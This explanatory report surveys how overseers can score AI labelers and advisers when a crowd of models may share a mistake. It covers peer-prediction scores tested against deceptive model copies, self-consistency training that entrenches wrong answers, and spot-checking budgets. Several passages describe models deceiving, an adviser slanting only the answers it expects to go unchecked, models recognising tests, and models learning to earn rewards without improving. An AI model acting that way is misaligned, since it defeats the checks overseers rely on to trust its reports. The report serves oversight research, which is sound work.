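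Not all of those models were rare experts. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models hadn't seen, and one had a faulty answer option, so a lone correct answer may have been a lucky guess. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised rule can recover the right answers, but majority voting is the only one they report testing. An overseer who has past questions with known outcomes can do better. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) found this by learning how to weight 15 models' forecasts.

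When nearly all models disagree with the answer key, the key is sometimes wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But the key was right for most of the 160 questions that all 37 models missed.

### Predicting one answer from another

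Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, propose a score that doesn't count matches. Like Lu and colleagues' method for paper reviews, it uses a predictor model. Each model being scored takes a turn as the source, and each of the others as the target. The predictor estimates how likely the target's answer is, both with and without reading the source's answer. The source's score for that target is

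log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The score is positive if the predictor gives the target's answer a higher probability when it is shown the source's answer. The predictor doesn't have to assess whether either answer is right, so it can be much smaller than the models it helps to score.

The predictor's prompt describes two students called Alice and Bob. It contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer. The overseer calculates the probability that the predictor assigns to the text Bob actually wrote. For the second estimate, the prompt contains only the questions and Bob's earlier answers.

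If the predictor's probabilities are right, the average score equals the mutual information between the two answers, so the method has much the same guarantee as the mutual-information rule. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the labelers and predictors share a prior about how everyone's answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

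Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a prior. A second theorem lets priors differ within limits, as long as labelers' and predictors' priors come from the same population. Nobody can then expect to gain more than a small amount ε by lying, except with probability δ, if the numbers of labelers and of predictors are each at least

(16*C* / ε) × ln(*C* / ε + *K* / δ)

Here *K* is the number of possible answers, and *C* reflects how strongly answers can be related and how far priors can differ. If *C* is 2, ε is 0.1, *K* is 4 and δ is 5%, the proof requires about 1,500 labelers and 1,500 predictors. Most of the experiments used a handful of labelers and one predictor, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to them.

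### What small predictors achieved

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and general knowledge. The models answered in free text and included their reasoning. The researchers used the known answers only to check the results.

In one experiment, researchers trained a version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. The model had eight billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the Llama model. Training on grades from a judge model with seven billion parameters recovered less.

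Four copies of the model supplied the answers for scoring, and only one was told to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that the score can move a model back towards an honest majority, but it doesn't test whether the score would move a mistaken majority towards an expert.

Qiu and colleagues ran honest and deceptive copies of the same model and checked how well the scores distinguished them. Surprisingly, the scores did this best when the predictor was much smaller than the models, and they still worked when the models were over 100 times its size. Judge models that graded the answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

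Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on a witness, so the witness's honesty matters more than it does to a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone.

The pattern is uneven, however. This table shows how often an honest copy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, outscored a deceptive copy:

| Predictor | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
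| SmolLM, 360 million parameters | 78.5% |
| Qwen, 500 million | 80.3% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 76.9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 44.3% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 74.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 67.3% |

The smallest predictors did best, but the three-billion-parameter one did worse than chance. A larger model from the same family did well.

### What a rare expert would earn

Qiu and colleagues give a reason to expect the score to favour an expert. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, so her answer can help the predictor imitate less-informed labelers. They argue that a less-informed answer can't help the predictor anticipate a better-informed one.

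This isn't true of bare answers. Suppose the predictor gives each labeler a 3% chance of writing "Maine", and raises this to 20% after reading another labeler's "Maine". Reading "Maine" then lowers its probability for "Florida" from 97% to 80%. For its probabilities to be consistent, reading "Florida" must lower its probability for "Maine" from 3% to about 2.5%. Both probabilities fall by the same proportion, so the expert and the crowd member each score −0.19 when the other is the target. This holds for any two answers if the predictor's probabilities are consistent, because the score can also be written as

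log [P(both answers) / (P(source's answer) × P(target's answer))]

Swapping the source and the target changes nothing.

An expert can therefore outscore a crowd member only through the scores each earns with other labelers. If she is the only one of a hundred to write "Maine", she scores −0.19 with everyone and ranks last, while the crowd members average just above zero. If ten labelers write "Maine", each expert averages about −0.003 and each crowd member about −0.015. The experts are barely ahead, and only because "Maine" was more common than predicted.

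Full reasoning can help the expert if it reveals what the crowd will say. Take the pool of labelers from the earlier yes-or-no example, where a tenth are experts and the crowd errs together on 30% of the questions. Suppose the predictor knows how the labelers' answers are related but nothing about the questions themselves. These are the average scores in bits:

| What the expert writes | Expert | Crowd member |
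|---|---|---|
| Only the right answer | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| The right answer and what the crowd will say | 1.09 | 1.00 |

In the second row, an expert's text lets the predictor work out every crowd member's answer, so she scores as well against them as they do against one another. Her small lead comes entirely from being scored against the other experts, whose texts also contain both pieces of information. A lone expert who explained both answers would only tie with the crowd.

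Real reasoning often won't contain the second piece of information, because a model that works out the right answer directly has no need to mention the popular mistake. The answers in these experiments also ran to hundreds of words, and Qiu and colleagues note that the reasoning dominates the score. If the crowd's members explain their mistake in much the same way, each explanation makes the others easier to predict, which could add more to their scores than being right adds to the expert's.

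The symmetry also makes the tests with one honest and one deceptive copy harder to interpret. A predictor with consistent probabilities would give the two copies equal scores for predicting each other, but the honest copy usually scored higher. Small models may be able to use an honest explanation better than a deceptive one. That would help an overseer, but the theorems don't imply it, so it may not hold for other models.

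### Where the score misleads

Qiu and colleagues compared models' average scores in each domain with their average accuracy there. The correlation depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In mathematics, a good solution contains steps that probably make other solutions easier to predict, including those that go wrong partway. Questions about state capitals or distances to Africa require less working out. In general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy, so this scoring may penalize the experts in this report's main examples.

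These are averages over many questions. An overseer who has to decide whether to believe one dissenter needs the score to work for individual answers. Qiu and colleagues tested this with models of half a billion to eight billion parameters:

| Parameters in the predictor or judge | Correlation of predictor-based score with correctness | Correlation of judge's grade with correctness |
|---|---|---|
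| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low even for a good score. That can explain why the positive figures are small, but not why the last two figures for predictors are negative. With the largest predictor, right answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a predictor by trying several on tasks with known answers, so an overseer with no known answers would risk choosing one that favors wrong answers.

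The score can also fail when too many labelers deceive. In a pool of four Llama copies with a seven-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored above the honest ones. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, the honest copies scored higher when one or two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

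Qiu and colleagues also used this smaller predictor to check how each copy's score would change if it switched between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same. A copy generally scored higher by being honest, however many of the others were deceptive. The score could therefore give every labeler a reason to be honest, even in a pool where it couldn't reliably rank the honest labelers first.

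Qiu and colleagues tested whether the score only measures how closely an answer resembles the majority's. They built a pool from three model families, with an honest and a deceptive version of each, so that neither kind was in the majority. Small predictors again separated the two kinds better than large ones did. The same was true when one of the deceptive models had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive.

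So the score does more than reward resemblance to a majority. But models instructed to deceive can each invent a different falsehood, while honest models often agree on the truth. None of these experiments tested a pool like the one in the Africa example, where ninety honest labelers share a misconception.

### Training a model on its own majority answer

Developers can also use agreement among a single model's answers as a reward in training. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this test-time reinforcement learning in *TTRL*. For each problem, the model writes 64 answers. The most common one becomes the label, and training makes the model more likely to write answers that match it. This is a form of output agreement in which all the peers are the same model.

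The gains can be large. The accuracy of a Qwen model with seven billion parameters rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of mathematics problems. On graduate-level science questions, however, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. In another test, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority vote's accuracy before training, so the model was doing more than copying its original majority answers.

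Zuo and colleagues explain why this can work even when the majority answer is usually wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so most of them differed from the majority answer and correctly received no reward, even when the majority answer was also wrong.

Most rewards can be correct even when the scoring harms rare correct answers. Suppose six of the 64 answers give the same wrong number, two are right, and the other 56 are spread across other wrong numbers. The 56 correctly earn nothing, so 88% of the rewards are correct. But the six matching wrong answers earn a point each, and the two right answers earn nothing.

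He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that if the majority answer stays the same and training keeps making it more common, the model ends up giving that answer every time. In an idealised version, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor and shrinks the probabilities of all the other answers in proportion. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% and various others 30%. If each round doubles the odds of the majority answer, five rounds raise the wrong answer to about 96% and cut the right one to about 2%.

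Taking more samples wouldn't make the right answer win the vote, just as adding labelers doesn't help on a misleading question. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for problems with two possible answers. Finding problems where more samples don't help generally takes outside supervision, so the paper's training method tackles only the errors caused by chance in sampling.

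*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through training. Across three models and two problem sets, the models learned to solve only 0.7% of the problems and got worse at 21.6%. Most of the overall gain came from more consistent answers to problems they could already solve.

The damage was greatest in the weakest of the three, a Llama model with three billion parameters. It got worse at 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems and newly learned 0.2%, yet its overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so an overseer watching only the average would have missed the damage. On the problems it ended up failing, the right answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. The strongest model, which could already solve most of the problems, got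 worse at only 0.8%.

Other researchers found a similar rise and fall in accuracy over longer runs. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for consistent answers at first worked about as well as training it on correct answers, but later risked collapse as the model learned to be consistent instead of correct. A study by He and colleagues found the same pattern with five rewards based on a model's own outputs. Even with the study's most stable settings, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

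Training a model on 25 problems one at a time, with its confidence as the reward, turned two wrong answers right and one right answer wrong. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answers it already gave. But training on a problem the model got wrong sometimes helped it solve a different one, and small datasets didn't cause the collapse that large ones did. The method may therefore be reasonably safe for a short run on a small set of problems.

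The results also depend on what the model already knows. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that a Qwen model gained 16.3 percentage points on MATH-500 but only 3.0 on a set of logic puzzles, where it started at 2.2%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen models with strong earlier training in mathematics and science could improve when their rewards were not based on true answers. Llama models without that background quickly learned to earn the reward but improved little on new problems.

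Lin and colleagues try to protect minority answers when a problem's majority answer keeps changing. In that case, their method gives a small reward to any other answer that makes up at least a quarter of the samples, and reduces the reward for matching the majority. It also often skips problems where one answer has come to dominate after competing with others. This raised the Llama model's average accuracy on four sets of problems from 24.1% to 29.2%, and cut the share of problems it got worse at from 60.2% to 28.0%. But a right answer that appears in only a tenth of the samples still gets no reward, because it falls below the threshold.

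*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) replaces the majority vote with a search for a cohesive group of answers, judged by their agreement, the similarity of their reasoning and the model's confidence. Across 42 combinations of models and tests, this raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for majority-vote training. The method could select a minority of answers if their reasoning is more cohesive than the majority's, but it would still favour a mistake that the model makes consistently and confidently.

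*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds an outside check to the vote. The check raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% with the plain vote to 20.8%. On MATH-500, the relative gain over the plain vote grew from 0.2% on the easiest problems to 4.3% on the hardest.

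## Telling a rare expert from a mistaken outlier with a few verified answers

Ten radiologists read the same five scans. Nine of them agree every time, and the tenth disagrees with them twice. Here are their readings, with what biopsies would find in two possible worlds:

| Scan | The nine | The tenth | Biopsy in world A | Biopsy in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malignant | Malignant | Malignant | Malignant |
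| 2 | Benign | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| 3 | Benign | Malignant | Malignant | Benign |
| 4 | Benign | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| 5 | Malignant | Benign | Benign | Malignant |

If nine radiologists agree on every scan and a tenth disagrees with them on two, she may be a rare expert who is right on every scan, or the other nine may be right on every scan, which makes her the worst of the ten. The readings are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the readings must give her the same score. If it ranks her first when she is the expert, it also ranks her first when she is the worst. More scans or more radiologists wouldn't help, because any table of answers is consistent with a given labeler always being right.

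Asking labelers to predict how others will vote isn't enough to tell a rare expert from a mistaken outlier. A radiologist with a false theory can predict that others will disagree with her as well as an expert can, as can the members of McCoy's doomsday sect. The surprisingly popular method can determine whether she is right only by assuming that labelers know roughly how the votes would fall if she were right and if she were wrong, and the overseer can't confirm that assumption from the reports.

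A biopsy for scan 3 or scan 5 would show whether we are in world A or world B. Biopsies for the other three scans would come out the same in both. The radiologists' training and equipment could provide weaker evidence. World A becomes more likely if the nine all trained with an atlas that leaves out one kind of tumour, and world B becomes more likely if the tenth has a faulty monitor.

### How many answers to check

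Experts make mistakes and mistaken outliers are sometimes right, so one verified answer is rarely enough to tell them apart. A yes-or-no question is a dispute if the dissenter and the crowd answer it differently, so exactly one side is right. Suppose an expert would be right in 80% of disputes and a mistaken outlier in 20%, and the overseer initially considers the dissenter equally likely to be either.

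Each dispute that the dissenter wins multiplies the odds that she is an expert by 80/20, or 4, and each one she loses divides them by 4. If she is an expert, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

(0.8 − 0.2) × ln 4 = 0.83

per check. Odds of 99 to 1 have a logarithm of 4.60, so reaching them takes about 4.60/0.83 = 5.5 checks, or six in round numbers.

Because of luck, an expert's odds after six checks can vary, with a 66% chance of being above 99 to 1, a 25% chance of being 16 to 1, and an 8% chance of being even. An overseer who wants a 95% chance of getting past 99 to 1 should plan for 14 checks. Checking one dispute at a time and stopping when either side leads by four takes fewer checks on average, between six and seven.

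If the overseer picks items at random instead, most checks are wasted. On an item where everyone agrees, the dissenter and the crowd are right or wrong together, so the answer says nothing about which of them to believe. If disputes make up 10% of items, random checking takes about 55 checks to do the work of six. The cost also depends heavily on how different experts and outliers are:

| Expert right in | Outlier right in | Disputes to check | Items to check at random |
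|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of disputes | 10% of disputes | 3 | 26 |
| 80% | 20% | 6 | 55 |
| 70% | 30% | 14 | 136 |
| 60% | 40% | 57 | 567 |

The starting odds matter much less. An overseer who expects one dissenter in a hundred to be an expert needs to check 11 disputes on average, and that number rises only to 14 if the expected share is one in a thousand. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result for forecasting competitions, where the number of events needed to find the best of *n* honest forecasters grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

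They worry that outcomes are a noisy guide to skill. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% scores badly despite being nearly right. They use the outcomes to learn how best to combine the other forecasters' predictions, for instance by averaging the most accurate ones, and score each forecaster against that combination. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted performance on new questions better than scores based directly on outcomes did. The method suits competitions with many strong entrants. A lone expert would fare less well, because the combination leaves out her own forecasts, so she is compared with people who know less.

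Random errors in the verified answers only slow the overseer down. If the checker is wrong 10% of the time, whichever side is right, the overseer needs about nine checks instead of six. Errors that favour the crowd are worse, because they can lead the overseer to reject a real expert. Suppose the checker shares some of the crowd's misconceptions and wrongly sides with it in half of the disputes that the expert wins. The expert then appears to be right in only 40% of disputes. After six checks, an overseer who trusts the checker and still uses the 80% and 20% figures will typically put the odds at about 5 to 1 against her being an expert.

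### Disputes that are hard to check

The disputes that matter most may also be the hardest to check. A biopsy is expensive, and a long-term forecast takes years to resolve. So an overseer will tend to check the easy disputes, and the odds of 99 to 1 then apply only to disputes like those. A dissenter who is good at spotting common tumours may still be wrong about rare ones. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) similarly argue, according to Anthropic's summary, that when AI systems do research, flawed human judgment lets their errors pass undetected on tasks that are hard to supervise.

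If an adviser deliberately slants a fifth of her answers and the overseer checks six at random, the overseer has a 74% chance of catching at least one slanted answer. But if she knows which answers the overseer can check and slants only the others, the chance is zero, and her perfect record on the checked answers makes her look trustworthy.

The overseer can make this harder by collecting the answers first and then choosing disputes to check at random, so that any dispute might be checked, including those that are expensive to check. A small chance of being checked may not deter an adviser, though. If the overseer checks one in fifty of the expensive disputes, an adviser who slants her answers on ten of them will escape 82% of the time, so the penalty for getting caught has to be large.

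Drawing lots also works less well if the adviser can recognise a check. For its automated audits of the model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal states for signs that it treated the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The figure makes a clean test record harder to interpret, but without such an estimate it doesn't show that the model behaves worse when nobody is testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded, and cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability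 across settings.

### Paying for agreement with an occasional trusted report

Verified answers can also help determine labelers' pay. Gao and colleagues, whose impossibility result for shallow cues was described earlier, consider an overseer who has a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, grade a random share *p* of the essays that students grade. They compare two pay rules. Both pay students for agreeing with the trusted grade on essays that have one. On the other essays, the mixed rule pays by peer prediction and the simpler rule pays everyone the same flat amount.

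Under a condition that the known rules meet, the simpler rule never needs more trusted grades than the mixed rule, even though the mixed rule also uses the students' reports about each other's essays.

The earlier essay example can show why. In it, a careful reader judges quality correctly 70% of the time, and an essay's length is unrelated to its quality. Let the trusted evaluator be right 90% of the time, and let careful reading cost a student effort worth 0.02 points. With a correction for chance, a careful verdict earns 0.16 points on average when the overseer checks it, and a verdict based on length earns nothing. Under the simpler rule, a student should read carefully if

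*p* × 0.16 − 0.02 > 0

which holds when *p* is above 12.5%. What the other students do makes no difference to her.

Now pay for the unchecked essays with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Students earn 0.08 points per unchecked essay if they all read carefully, but 0.50 if they all grade by length. For careful reading to leave them better off, the trusted grades have to make up for that difference:

*p* × 0.16 + (1 − *p*) × 0.08 − 0.02 > (1 − *p*) × 0.50

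This requires *p* to be above 76%. The overseer could instead try to make grading by length unstable, so that a single student would gain by abandoning it while the rest of the class kept using it. That requires a *p* of 79%, because she would lose half a point on every unchecked essay.

A student who expects a check but makes no effort has some shortcut that works best for her. The general condition is that, without checks, it would be an equilibrium for everyone to use this shortcut, and it would earn them higher rewards than honest grading, even if careful reading took no effort. When the condition holds, peer prediction only adds to the incentive that the checks have to overcome. Gao and colleagues show that it holds for every peer prediction rule they knew of that works for small groups and without advance knowledge of how the signals are distributed. They assume a cue that makes each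 grade equally common and, for rules that also collect forecasts, a symmetric scoring rule. The condition holds because everyone sees the cue alike, so using it produces perfect agreement, which these rules reward.

The flat payment also works for the expert on the Africa question. She loses nothing by writing "Maine" when nobody checks and gains when the trusted evaluator does, no matter how many of her peers write "Florida". But if she expects the evaluator to say "Florida" too, she has the same reason to hide what she knows as she had under output agreement.

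Gao and colleagues also assume that careful work earns enough extra in a check to be worth the effort. That assumption fails in the essay example once students can also judge an essay by its writing. A verdict based on the writing is right about quality 74% of the time, so it earns 0.19 points in a check, more than the 0.16 for a careful verdict. Even if the overseer checked every essay, each student would do better by grading the writing. One remedy would be to concentrate the checks on essays whose writing and content suggest different verdicts. On those, a careful verdict is still right 70% of the time, but one based on the writing is right only 10% of the time.

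Gao and colleagues suggest making the chance of a check depend on the reports, though they leave this for later work. The overseer could then concentrate on disputes, but labelers could avoid checks by agreeing with the crowd. Suppose a dissenter is 80% sure of her answer and earns one point if a check shows she is right. The flat payment she would get by agreeing has to be below 0.8 points, or she will prefer to agree.

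A separate proposal by de Alfaro and colleagues, described by Gao and colleagues, gets more use out of trusted grades by arranging students in layers. Teaching staff check the top layer, and peer prediction is used to score the layers below. Honest grading is then the only equilibrium, as long as the top layer has enough reason to be honest. But if an expert's score depends on honest peers who share the crowd's mistake, she will again lose points for being right.

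### Test questions that everyone passes

Overseers can often spend less by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. These questions catch labelers who guess or don't read the question. They may do little to identify experts, because an overseer without expertise will mostly know answers that the crowd knows too.

Suppose the crowd gets 98% of the test questions right and an expert gets 99%. The expert would need to answer about 1,500 questions, on average, before the overseer could be 99 to 1 confident that she wasn't an ordinary member of the crowd. In the earlier example, six disputes were enough. A test on which everybody guesses is just as unhelpful.

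AI developers face a version of this problem as their tests become too easy. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty together with each test-taker's ability. They found that many of the benchmark tasks now provide little information about current models, although a harder set still distinguishes between them.

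An overseer can keep a record of questions on which labelers disagreed and, if the answers later become known, use those questions to test new labelers. They can make good test questions because they are the kind of case where an expert would stand out. The overseer has to keep the answers private, and if the labelers are AI models, there is also a risk that the answers were in their training data.

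### Choosing between advisers

Sometimes the overseer has only two advisers, who disagree about something the overseer can't judge. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered five kinds of evidence that a novice might use in this situation: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each side, what third parties such as universities and professional bodies think of each expert, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

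Even when the experts are human, their arguments are of limited use to a novice, who often can't assess the premises. Goldman thought a novice might still learn something from how well each expert answers the other's objections. With AI models, this is a poor indicator of which one is right, because they can write a fluent defence of either side on request. An argument helps more if it leads to something the overseer can check, such as a calculation or a quotation.

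Goldman was also wary of relying on the number of people who agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, the agreement of a thousand followers is no more evidence than the guru's word alone. Additional experts add evidence only if they have some independent ability to tell true from false. Language models learn from much of the same text, and Kim and colleagues' finding that models tend to choose the same wrong options is a good reason to discount their agreement.

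Third-party opinions also work fairly well for judging models, with test results and outside evaluations in place of degrees, but they are only as good as the tests, for the reasons above. Interests also matter, though they differ from a human expert's. A model earns no fee for its advice, but its developer may have a stake in the answer, and training may have rewarded the model for pleasing users. Two models from rival companies could share the bias toward pleasing users.

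Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that a novice can judge an expert's record without already having the expertise, because some claims become easy to check later. Someone who knows no astronomy can't assess a prediction of an eclipse on a certain day, but can look up at the sky when the day comes.

A track record is also the easiest evidence for an overseer to collect about an AI adviser. No human expert would work through a thousand resolved disputes from the archives, but a model can answer them in an afternoon, and the overseer can then consult the same model about a new dispute. The record loses much of its value when the developer replaces the model, or if the model can tell resolved disputes from unresolved ones.

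### When the answer key is other experts' opinions

Some questions have no verified answers, and the best available check is the judgment of respected experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of this kind for judging AI safety research proposals. They argue that human judgment has to serve as the ground truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. The ten researchers recruited to score them had six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, the answer key is the preference of a single researcher, who had to report strong confidence and score the two proposals at least two points apart.

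Baig and colleagues needed these filters because researchers' first impressions agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement with researchers from outside the discussion rose to 68% for strongly confident judgments made after discussion, and Baig and colleagues estimate it at 77% for the final 92 pairs. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but more came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what matters.

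The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60% of the time. The other 18 models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, with a margin of roughly ten percentage points on each score.

In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgments with each other. One of the benchmark's authors replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another commenter estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

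It is harder to say how the test would score a judge who was better than the researchers. Suppose first that the researchers make errors independently and equally often. If they agree with one another on 77% of pairs, each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then match the answer key on about 87% of pairs, more often than the researchers match one another, so the test would correctly rank her above them.

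Suppose that the researchers share some mistaken tastes, such as a liking for a fashionable technique that doesn't work. They agree with one another as often as before, but on 30% of pairs they share a preference for the worse proposal. A perfect judge would then match the key on only 65% of pairs and rank well below the researchers. With these figures, she falls behind once their shared taste is wrong on more than about 13% of pairs. A model that had learned to imitate the researchers, including their mistakes, would easily outscore her, so training models to score well on such a test would reward that imitation.

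So a score of 60% measures how much a model's preferences differ from the researchers' without showing whose are better. But some evidence suggests the models were making mistakes. Several changed their estimates considerably when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. Many also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its research question, despite instructions not to. On pairs that shared a question, Fable 5 matched the key 31% of the time when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't.

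If Fable 5 were a better judge than the researcher behind the key, we might expect it to side with the other researchers when they disagreed with the key. Fable 5 sided with the key on 9 of the 16 pairs where they disagreed. This doesn't suggest that it is the better judge, but 16 pairs are too few to rule that out.

Scoring judges by results can reveal one who is better than the experts. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on each of eight open-ended problems in AI development, and a separate, fixed AI agent coded and ran them. The models were scored on how much progress their experiments produced, compared with the best attempt by a human expert on each problem. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the experts using less than half as much computing. If the models had instead been scored on whether experts would have picked the same experiments, Opus 5.5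 could have lost points wherever its choices were better.

This result doesn't show that models can judge proposals, because choosing a good proposal is a different skill from designing experiments for a fixed problem. To test whether they can, an overseer could take pairs of proposals on which a model and the researchers disagree, fund both and compare the results. Baig and colleagues started from human proposals for four-month projects with one or two researchers each. Testing six disputed pairs would require twelve projects of that size, and someone would still have to judge which project in each pair turned out better.
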